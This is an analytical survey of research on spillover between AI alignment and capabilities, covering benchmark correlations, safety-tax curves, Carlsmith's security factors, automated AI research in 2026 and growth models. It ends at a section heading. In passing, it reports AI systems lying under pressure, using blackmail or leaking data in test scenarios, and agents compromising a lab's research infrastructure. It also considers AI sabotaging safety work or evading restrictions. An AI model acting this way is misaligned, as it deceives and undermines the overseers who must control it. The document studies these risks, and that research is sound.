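Capabilities researchers have used an interpretability result at least once. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, the parts of a language model that complete repeated patterns. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to find out why a type of model that needs less compute lagged behind the standard one, and they designed an improved version. They also used an older memory test that exposed much the same weakness, so they might have found the design without the interpretability result. Even when researchers explain where their idea came from, it is hard to know how much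 time the alignment work saved them.

Nate Soares wrote in 2023 that he still supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers come to understand AI systems well enough to significantly advance capabilities, he wants them to keep the results to themselves. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), argued that the question has no general answer. They recommended widely publishing work that is unlikely to advance capabilities much and first circulating the rest among a few trusted people.

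The case for openness is that outsiders can check the results and build on them, and that many of the people who might use the tools to catch a deceptive model are outside any trusted circle. Hobbhahn and Chan's rule keeps most of these benefits if researchers can recognise risky results in advance. This is hard because a result about repeated patterns doesn't look like a design for a new kind of model until somebody uses it to build one. The rule probably works best for tools with an obvious use, such as a method for finding which parts of a network are wasted.

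### Judging work by the balance it leaves

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose judging work by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, which doesn't require anyone to label a project. They warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. Making a model more capable often makes it safer in some respects, for example by reducing its errors, but such work doesn't meet their standard if capabilities rise just as much.

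They put the rule into a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. It asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities, how it might hasten dangerous AI, and whether it advances tasks that capability researchers already work on. It also asks whether the safety gain is only a result of greater capability. Researchers answer in words and want their papers published, so the sheet is more useful for prompting them to reconsider their work than for comparing projects.

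The rule is also ambiguous until someone defines the balance. Suppose it is the stock of safety knowledge divided by the stock of capability knowledge, with invented values of 10 and 100. A project that adds one unit of safety and five of capability raises the first stock by 10 percent and the second by 5 percent, so the balance improves. If the balance is instead the difference between the stocks, it gets worse, because the gap widens from 90 to 94. The 2015 ratio test would also reject the project if more alignment research than capability research remained, because it compares a project with the work still to do, not the work already done.

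### Safety benchmarks that mostly measured capability

Two years later Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to replace such judgements with data. In *Safetywashing*, they tested whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

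They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated the single weighted combination that varied most between models, which captured about 71 percent of the variation, and used it as each model's capability score. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher is safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 models where they had an estimate of compute.

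| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
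| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% | −15% |
| Sycophancy | not just agreeing with the user | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% | −91% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and Ren and colleagues also found that nobody could reliably predict which ones by reasoning about them. For example, two image benchmarks test resistance to misleading pictures. The one made of difficult natural photographs had a correlation of 98 percent with ordinary accuracy, while the one made by altering images mathematically had a correlation of −42 percent.

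A small change in scoring can make the same difference. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the average squared gap between the probability the model states and what happens. A model that states 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while one that states 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, which is worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and its correlation with accuracy was 96 percent, compared with 20 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

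Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and concentrating on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. This is good advice for finding neglected problems, but the correlations only measure how safety scores change as models become more capable. They don't measure spillover, the effect of safety research on capabilities, which is what a funder wants to know. A method that only stopped a fixed model from repeating misconceptions would have no direct spillover, even though the correlation for TruthfulQA is 81 percent. Research on jailbreaks could help a company sell a stronger model, even though jailbreak benchmarks have a low correlation with capability. The study left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks to test.

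The difference matters when someone builds the correlation into a model. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a body that helps AI companies cooperate, charges them a fee for the resulting speed-up and spends the money on alignment research. If the body collects $R$ a year, then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha(1-\rho)R, \qquad \mu = \mu_0 + \kappa\rho R,$$

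where $\lambda$ is the rate at which companies learn to make AI safe, $\mu$ is the growth rate of capabilities, and $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ set how strongly money affects each. For $\rho$, the share that leaks, Kapelko uses the correlation from *Safetywashing*. A dollar spent on avoiding misconceptions would then buy 19 cents' worth of safety and leak 81 cents into capabilities. Nothing in the 2024 data supports that, since agreement between two rankings isn't a share of anyone's spending. The formula also has no place for the negative correlations, because it requires $\rho$ to lie between 0 and 1.

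### What later measurements found

Much of the newer work tests how models behave instead of what they know, and scores on these tests correlate less strongly with capability, or correlate negatively. Truthfulness is the clearest case. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lying from being mistaken by first establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −60 percent between compute and honesty. Results on TruthfulQA had suggested that making models larger would solve the problem.

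*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose dangerous actions and finds that this is only weakly related to general capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It also finds that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

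The correlations may depend heavily on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

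The results for capability changed in a similar way. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to use blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). In a larger set of 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the underlying relation may not have changed. This also casts some doubt on the weaker results in *Safetywashing*. With 26 models, a true correlation of zero will often produce a measured correlation of 20 percent in either direction, so a figure of 33 or −31 percent means little, while figures above 80 percent are hard to explain by chance.

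Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who built them, and that among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged close to zero. These results fit the view that developers' choices matter more than scale. They are encouraging for efforts to improve safety separately from capability, but they come from finished models and so can't show what any one piece of research contributed.

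### The trade-off as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, looks for the trade-off inside a single model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and one can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that shifting these points in one direction makes the model safer and that shifting them in another makes it better at some task. Alignment training can shift them only by a limited distance $B$, because developers penalise large departures from the original model. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions and $\Delta_C$ is the change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety is

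$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

The "tax rate" $\tau$ is the squared share of the safety direction that lies along the capability direction, so for a single capability it equals $\cos^2\alpha$. A developer who keeps capability unchanged can still gain $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$ in safety. The table shows this gain for $B=1$.

| Angle | Capability change when safety gain is largest (1) | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Tax rate |
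|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The second column is a kind of leakage ratio, the capability gained per unit of safety when a developer aims only to maximize safety. At 60 degrees the ratio is a half, and the developer could avoid any capability gain by giving up 13 percent of the safety gain.

The table also shows a problem with the tax rate. At zero degrees the formula gives $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together, and safety gains reduce capability only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. Yet Young describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one. Because the tax rate squares the cosine, it is the same at 60 degrees, where capability rises with safety, as at 120 degrees, where it falls. A company would welcome 60 degrees and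 be reluctant to accept 120, while someone worried about spillover might prefer 120.

Young's most useful prediction is that part of the tax should shrink in larger models. This part comes from directions that overlap only because a model has to pack many features into limited space. With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, it averages about 100/4,096, or 2.4 percent. Other overlaps should remain at any size. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively may draw on the same understanding of the reader. Researchers could test this prediction by measuring the overlap for each task across models of different sizes.

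Nobody has yet done so for this theory. Young reports no new experiments and shows only that the theory fits earlier findings, such as the finding that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities. He says these findings don't count as evidence, because any model with an adjustable trade-off would fit them. The theory also covers only small changes and average behaviour, and it assumes that someone has already found the right safety direction. Even if it is correct, it describes only what a technique does to one model. Most of the spillover that Habryka attributed to RLHF came through investment and competition, which can't be measured by an angle inside a network.

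### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Andrew Critch, the source of the two-fuel-tank picture, has since rejected the idea that research lies on a line from safety to capabilities. He argues that advances in alignment almost always shorten the time to AGI, because companies immediately use any better way of making AI do what people want in their products and their developers' tools. An obedient model can help someone build an unsafe AGI, and a truthful one can answer that person's questions. So in his view, whether an advance helps people depends on who uses it.

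Critch thinks shorter timelines sometimes make people safer, so he doesn't conclude that alignment research is bad. If AGI comes late, for instance, it might arrive in a world with so much spare computing power that it could advance very abruptly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more pessimistic. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give people, whether or not it escapes their control, and that much alignment work hastens that danger.

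Christiano replies to this kind of argument that keeping AI bad at following instructions to slow it down is like opposing a simpler tax code because painful taxes are unpopular. Ball and Hackemann warn that censors can use alignment methods, but they oppose halting the research. They point to people already harmed by badly aligned chatbots, and expect the stakes to rise as AI acts with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests looking for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control over what a system does. Such methods, if they exist, would reduce the conflict, though companies would have less reason to adopt them.

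Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, accepts the distinction between alignment and capabilities as a guide for individuals choosing what to work on, but thinks it is far too weak to organise a society around. Even safety researchers disagree about which work belongs in which category, and the same people often do both, so he expects that a campaign to promote one and stop the other would produce bad advocacy and corrupt institutions. He says alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove that their work had no effect on capabilities, just as renewable energy researchers wouldn't if they had to prove that theirs emitted no carbon.

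One person replied that the two errors aren't equally bad, because solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching dangerous capabilities before solving it could be disastrous. They therefore saw uncertainty about the boundary as a reason for caution. Another thought that society could recognise at least theoretical alignment work that involves no training of large models as a clear category. Ngo doubted that such work could succeed without experiments, and compared it to asking medieval theologians to find the correct theory of physics.

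The comparison with renewable energy supports a middle position. Engineers accept that making a wind turbine releases carbon, but they estimate how much and compare it with what the turbine saves. A funder can treat spillover the same way and work with rough estimates, but a regulator needs more accurate ones. Gan notes that enforcing a minimum share for safety requires a meaningful line between safety research, capability research and serving customers, and that safety work can still advance capabilities even when the regulator has measured the compute correctly. Companies would have a strong incentive to classify more of their work as safety research, unless a rule made them show results, for instance by publishing.

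### What a usable estimate would need

The simplest part is an experiment in which a group could apply its method to a fixed model and measure safety and capability before and after. The capability gain could be expressed as the extra training compute needed to achieve the same gain. If a method improves capability as much as 10 percent more compute would, and the compute available to developers grows tenfold a year, the gain corresponds to about 15 days of progress.

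Converting that into an effect on AGI requires guessing who else would have found the method, and when. If a rival would have found it six months later, the 15-day lead disappears after six months, and only the work the rival was spared still counts. If that was five researcher-years in a field that does 10,000 a year, it saved about four hours of the field's work. A full estimate would also include the effect of any money the method attracted in the meantime. For RLHF this was probably the largest term, and an experiment on a fixed model would miss it.

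Which capabilities are measured also matters. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks how often methods that reduce false statements also strengthen abilities a model would need to scheme against its developers, an effect that a general capability score could easily hide. For the safety side of the ratio, Gan wants laboratories to measure how quickly particular safety work lowers the assessed risk of catastrophe. This is even harder, because the assessment depends on experts' judgement.

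Citations could help trace who uses alignment research, but a small sample of projects could mislead. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, found that 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. If the flow from alignment to capabilities is similarly concentrated, funders will learn little about the total from a typical project. If one project in 100 caused most of the spillover, a random sample of 30 would miss every such project about three times in four. Investigators would therefore do better to start from major capability advances and trace them back.

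*Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique makes dangerous misuse easier. Authors could also record who they expect to use the technique to build stronger models, and how soon they think someone else would have found it. Other researchers could check those forecasts a few years later and learn whose judgement to trust.

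## Safety tax curves: how the safety needed changes as AI grows more capable

The amount of safety work AI needs may change as systems grow more capable, so even a good estimate of a project's spillover isn't enough to decide whether the project is worth doing. Gooen and Shovelain's ratio uses a single endpoint for alignment research. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replaced that endpoint with a curve that gives the safety required at every level of capability.

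### Problems people solve once and problems that keep coming back

Let $S(C)$ be the level of safety needed to avert the danger at capability level $C$. The shape of this curve depends on the kind of problem. It flattens once someone finds a solution that still works at larger scales, such as fire-resistant materials, which keep even much larger buildings from burning down. In computer security, the curve keeps rising because new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in.

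Most problems mix the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they use a little capacity in every message. Security work never ends, but a particular flaw can often be fixed completely.

Cotton-Barratt measures both quantities by the total invested so far, in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is then

$$\tau(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}.$$

A tax of 10 percent means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. Safety's share of the combined budget is lower, at $\tau/(1+\tau)$, so the one-third share that Bengio and his co-authors proposed is a tax of 50 percent.

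Investment in a technology can grow by orders of magnitude, so Cotton-Barratt plots $S$ against $C$ on logarithmic scales. Since $\log S = \log C + \log\tau$, each constant tax is a 45-degree line, and higher taxes give higher lines. The tax rises where the curve is steeper than 45 degrees and falls where it is shallower. He then redraws the graph with the tax on the vertical axis, which makes the peak easy to see.

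### A worked curve

The table follows an invented technology through three tenfold increases in capability.

| Capability $C$ | Safety required $S$ | Average tax $S/C$ | Extra safety per unit of extra capability since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% (from zero) |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 32% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 2% |

Between the second and third rows, developers add 90 units of capability and need 57 more units of safety, or 63 percent. The average rises for as long as the next step costs more than the average so far:

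$$\frac{d\tau}{dC} = \frac{S'(C)-\tau}{C}.$$

The first two tenfold increases in capability multiply the safety requirement by 30 and then by 20, so the tax rises. The last tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.3, so the tax falls sharply.

If the curve continues in a straight line beyond $C=100$, then $S = K + rC$, with $K$ at about 58 and $r$ at about 0.022. One can read $K$ as the effort needed to find a solution and $r$ as the effort needed to apply it for each unit of capability. The tax is then $K/C + r$, which falls towards 2.2 percent as $C$ grows.

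No single ratio suits all these stages. A constant tax of 10 percent gives a developer exactly enough safety at the start and more than enough at the end, when it has 100 units and needs 80. But at $C=100$ it has 10 units and needs 60. Even if a third of its total budget went to safety, it would still be 10 units short at that point. A constant tax of 60 percent is enough throughout, but at $C=1{,}000$ it gives the developer 600 units, more than seven times what it needs.

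The slope of the curve also determines whether a project with spillover produces enough safety to match the capability it adds. Suppose a project yields one unit of safety and five of capability. Between $C=10$ and $C=100$, five more units of capability require about 3.2 more units of safety, so the project adds less safety than its capability gains require. After $C=100$, they require only 0.11 more units, so the same project adds more than enough.

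Developers could lower the peak by doing safety work early, but Cotton-Barratt notes that some of that work may be impossible until AI reaches a certain capability. If developers can't start 40 of the 60 units before $C=50$, the tax between 50 and 100 is at least 80 percent, however much they did beforehand.

### How hard the peak is to pay for

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for most dangerous technologies to peak at a middle level of capability. A technology with little power needs little safety. At technological maturity, when nothing important is left to discover about the technology, the tax covers only the resources routinely needed to use it safely. In between, developers also have to do the safety research that isn't finished. The curve could have several peaks, or it could never rise above its long-run level if researchers finish the safety work early.

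He guesses that the height of the peak matters most. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, and extremely hard if safety ever needs a thousand times the investment that capability does. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one. If a breakthrough took the developer in the example from $C=10$ to $C=100$ overnight, almost all its new work would have to go to safety until it had made up the missing 57 units. People may tolerate a high tax more readily if it is brief. He ranks the long-run level last, although competition has the most time to erode safety spending there.

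Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with contours, each showing the investment that keeps risk at a given level. Suppose that at $C=100$ it takes 20 units of safety to bring the risk of catastrophe down to 10 percent, 60 units for 1 percent and 180 units for 0.1 percent. A society that won't tolerate more than a 1 percent risk then needs a safety tax of 60 percent. The graph also shows how much risk a society accepts if it limits the tax, which is 10 percent for a tax of 20 percent.

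For a technology that engineers understand well, the three contours might lie at 50, 60 and 70 units, because extra safety comes mostly from redundancy. For AI they are probably far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. They may move closer together as evidence comes in, but only if people can tell whether their safety work has succeeded.

The model is greatly simplified. Total investment combines the cost of research with the cost of running safeguards, so the curve depends on how widely people use the technology. The model also represents safety and capability as single quantities, which they are not, and a change in how AI works could make earlier safety investments less useful.

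### When AI does the research

Progress in AI can change the safety tax that later systems require, because better AI, unlike better solar panels, might help people do research and negotiate treaties.

Suppose AI multiplies the productivity of capability research by $a_C$ and that of safety research by $a_S$. If the next step needs $\tau$ units of safety work per unit of capability work, at the old productivity, then a developer has to divide its money in the ratio

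$$\frac{m_S}{m_C} = \tau\,\frac{a_C}{a_S},$$

where $m_S$ and $m_C$ are its spending on safety and capability. With $\tau$ at 60 percent, a tenfold gain for capability research and a twofold gain for safety research raise the tax to 300 percent. The reverse lowers it to 12 percent. If AI speeds up both equally, the tax stays where it was, though the developer reaches the peak sooner.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak will probably come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems, roughly as capable as people, have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base. Running their own secret laboratory would take enormous computing power, and manipulating an existing laboratory from inside would be hard if its staff were looking for signs of manipulation.

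This part of the argument relies on vigilance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company found in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It regained control, as Cotton-Barratt would expect, but the safety tax was already noticeable.

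At the other end of the capability range, he expects strongly superintelligent AI to need less safety investment. By then, researchers would have worked out much of the general theory with help from earlier systems, and they might be able to design minds that think safely and usefully by design, with little need for oversight. People would also agree more about which technical paths are dangerous, which would make it easier to coordinate on accepting a high safety tax.

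In the middle period, systems are dangerous and the theory is incomplete. AI is also most likely to have automated some fields of research but not others at this stage. Before then, people do most of the automating, and no field can get far ahead of the others. Afterwards, AI can do any kind of research, and progress depends on how developers allocate computing power.

Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect capability research to pull ahead of safety research, though the reverse is possible in principle. Capability research has clearer measures of success, which make it easier to automate. Safety research may also need philosophical competence to recognise which directions are safer. He suspects that capability research will eventually lose its advantage, because strongly superintelligent AI will have this competence and won't need simple measures of success.

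A commenter doubted this. They estimated that even a superintelligence trying to do what its users wanted would have a 30 to 40 percent chance of being, by default, competent enough at philosophy to avoid causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical mistakes. They noted that the leading language model of the time was much better at questions with clear answers, such as calculus, than at open-ended writing, and philosophy has fewer clear answers than almost any other subject.

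In reply, Cotton-Barratt distinguished strong philosophical competence from a weaker kind, which is skill at questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test, where a clear framework leads to better predictions. He counts how to keep AI faithful to its users' intentions among these questions. He thinks developers who keep AI faithful until it acquires the weaker competence are unlikely to fail at this later. He treats strong competence as an additional problem.

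The remaining disagreement is about what the safety tax has to cover. The tax can fall as he predicts if it covers only keeping AI faithful to people's intentions. But it may stay high long after the peak he predicts if it also has to cover preventing a faithful AI from helping people make a terrible philosophical mistake.

### Keeping capability within the safe range

In a 2025 series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same problem from a developer's point of view. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

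On Cotton-Barratt's graph, the top of the range is the highest $C$ whose safety requirement the developer has met. If straight lines join the points of the worked curve on logarithmic scales, 10 units of safety investment put the top of the range at about 25, and 20 units put it at about 43. Just past the peak, increasing investment from 60 units to 80 raises the top of the range from 100 to 1,000.

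Carlsmith argues that success depends on three "security factors". Safety progress widens the range of AI capabilities that can be developed safely, risk evaluation tracks where that range ends and where the frontier is, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when necessary. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to find it, and enough self-control to stand still until it is gone.

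Carlsmith also separates the difficulty of the problem, which is a fact of nature, from society's ability to cope with it. Suppose the tax has a 50 percent chance of peaking at 10 percent, a 30 percent chance of peaking at 60 percent and a 20 percent chance of peaking at 300 percent. A society that can meet a tax of up to 10 percent has a 50 percent chance of success. Raising that limit to 60 percent adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, but raising it further to 200 percent adds nothing. He therefore recommends making the improvements with the highest expected value rather than seeking safety in every imaginable case.

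Events in 2026 show how hard it can be to locate the frontier. In August, Anthropic reported on the risks of letting AI automate research. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

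Restraint can also have less effect than it seems to. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Chips assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so overall training continued almost as before.

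### Using AI labour for safety

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces better AI. In the safety loop, developers use AI they already trust to strengthen the security factors, so they can safely use more capable AI. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it. If capability research can use vast amounts of AI labour while safety research still depends on people, he thinks disaster is likely unless the safety problem is easy or developers hold back a great deal.

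Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity. A society that can only manage a limited pause would gain more by pausing then than earlier, because it would have much better tools to use during the pause. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to pause, since early restraint may make later restraint easier, and people are right to distrust anyone who promises to pause at the last second. The sweet spot might also not exist, or it might be very short, since doubling the speed of capabilities progress would halve its length.

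Several things could stop AI from helping with safety even during the sweet spot. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. AI systems that seek power might selectively sabotage safety work. Cotton-Barratt also worries about a third possibility, that the abilities needed for safety research may arrive later than those needed for capabilities research.

A commenter complained that Carlsmith had organised people's arguments about AI rather than the problem itself. The commenter argued that the safety range and the capability frontier affect each other, and that every developer has its own range and frontier. Carlsmith agreed that the two are linked but treated them separately for simplicity. Another critic saw no reason to expect AI to be as useful for safety research as for capability research, or to expect the remaining safety work to be much smaller. This critic also doubted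 that a comparable safety loop exists.

Whether it does depends largely on how well people can check safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is optimistic about empirical alignment work, which resembles ordinary science. People are good at evaluating ordinary science, although it is harder than reading a benchmark score. He is less confident about conceptual work, where people mostly have to think through the arguments and often disagree. Without a good check, an AI may learn to produce research that only looks convincing.

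He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to find better ways to check the rest. For example, researchers could run many experiments on how to supervise AI or detect deception. He is somewhat reassured because capability researchers also have to evaluate AI's work, so companies will invest in solving the problem. But those solutions could come too late, after AI has accelerated capability research.

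Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against waiting for automated researchers, because there will be no gap between the arrival of AI scientists and the large-scale deployment of powerful AI agents, and no brilliant insight for the scientists to find. It argues that safety will take several imperfect layers of defence and a lot of work before and after deployment. On this view, the curve for AI resembles the one for computer security, and the tax may never fall very far.

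### What AI could automate by late 2026

The tax will rise as Cotton-Barratt fears only if AI speeds up capability research and speeds up safety research less. The first condition now has considerable support. In November, OpenAI published a second report under the title *Research acceleration*. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of these increases may be due to researchers becoming better at choosing what to delegate.

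Similarly, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If AI made capability research 1.7 times as productive but safety research no more productive, a 60 percent safety tax would rise to 102 percent.

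The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The second condition is much harder to check, because OpenAI's figures divide tasks by type, not purpose. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at inference coding (writing the code that runs a finished model for its users). Safety and capability researchers both need to watch training runs, so the high score doesn't clearly favour either. The low score is some evidence against the claim that tasks with clear measures of success are automated early, since programmers can easily test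 whether inference code works and how fast it is.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports that claim better. It finds a clear acceleration on measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other tasks may not have sped up as much. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement, and OpenAI's August figures show that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Poor judgement holds back capability research too, but it will hold back safety research more if safety research depends more on conceptual work. OpenAI wrote in September that it couldn't assume safety would keep pace. A more direct test would compare agents' success on alignment and capability tasks that take people the same amount of time.

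### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

A high tax might be affordable if developers didn't have to pay it on everything. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post from 2026, proposes reserving very expensive, very safe AI agents for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a fraction $p$ of the work costs $m$ times as much as usual, total costs rise by

$$p(m-1).$$

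Making 0.1 percent of actions 100 times as expensive therefore adds about 10 percent to the total cost. An increase that small greatly weakens the usual objection to costly safety measures, which is that competitors will undercut whoever adopts them.

The post suggests two ways to separate critical tasks from the rest. Developers could learn to recognise them, starting with obvious candidates such as building the next frontier model. They could also redesign their processes so that fewer tasks are critical, as companies do when they give a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. Governments might require approved agents for certain decisions in AI development.

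The saving depends heavily on how accurately developers can identify the dangerous tasks. Suppose 0.1 percent of tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The filter then sends about 1.1 percent of all tasks to the expensive agents. If those agents cost a hundred times as much, total costs more than double, and the filter still misses one dangerous task in 20. Dangerous tasks may also be larger than average. If they make up 0.1 percent of tasks but 2 percent of the computing, the same hundredfold cost roughly triples total costs even with a perfect filter.

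According to the post, the plan would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, which is unlikely. That seems reasonable for deliberate misuse of powerful tools, but less so for an AI looking for a way around its restrictions, because it could start from a task nobody had thought to flag.

Concentration also reduces the running cost of safety more than the cost of research. At the peak of the worked curve, running costs are only about 2 of the 60 units, so cutting them would hardly help. But the plan would lower the peak if expensive safeguards could replace unfinished research, for example if a developer could safely build its next model with slow, closely supervised agents before anyone knew how to align faster ones.

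## Growth models: dividing a society's researchers between consumption and safety

How high a safety tax people will accept depends partly on how rich they are. Economists study this with growth models in which a society divides its researchers between work that raises consumption and work that keeps people alive. The split resembles the one between capability and alignment research but is much broader. Consumption research includes every technology that makes people richer, and safety research includes vaccines and pollution control as well as AI alignment. In most of these models, economists look for the division a planner would choose on everyone's behalf, and in some they also calculate the chance that humanity survives under that division.

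### Why richer people buy more safety

In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones modeled a society that chooses between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, such as new vaccines or safer highways. He found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, in which case the society should accept much slower consumption growth than it could achieve.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often write the well-being, or utility, from a year's consumption $c$ as

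$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where death counts as zero and $\bar u$ is a constant that makes life worth living. The larger $\gamma$ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone twice as rich gets only a quarter as much from an extra dollar. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value in this way. The number of years' consumption that a year of life is worth is

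$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \bar u\,c^{\gamma-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, utility is logarithmic and $v$ is $\bar u + \log c$. In a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones put $v$ at about 6 for the average American. If $\gamma$ is 2, doubling consumption raises $v$ to 13.

Suppose a safety measure costs everyone 1 percent of their consumption each year and saves a thousandth of a year of life per person. Today the measure is worth 0.6 percent of consumption, so people should turn it down. Once they are twice as rich, it is worth 1.3 percent, and they should buy it. They break even when they are 57 percent richer than today, at $v = 10$. With logarithmic utility, they would have to be 55 times as rich to break even.

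The same logic applies to the allocation of researchers. As people become willing to give up more consumption for safety, an idea that saves lives becomes more valuable relative to one that raises consumption, so a planner moves researchers towards safety. The planner would do this even without special concern for future generations.

### Risk that rises and then falls

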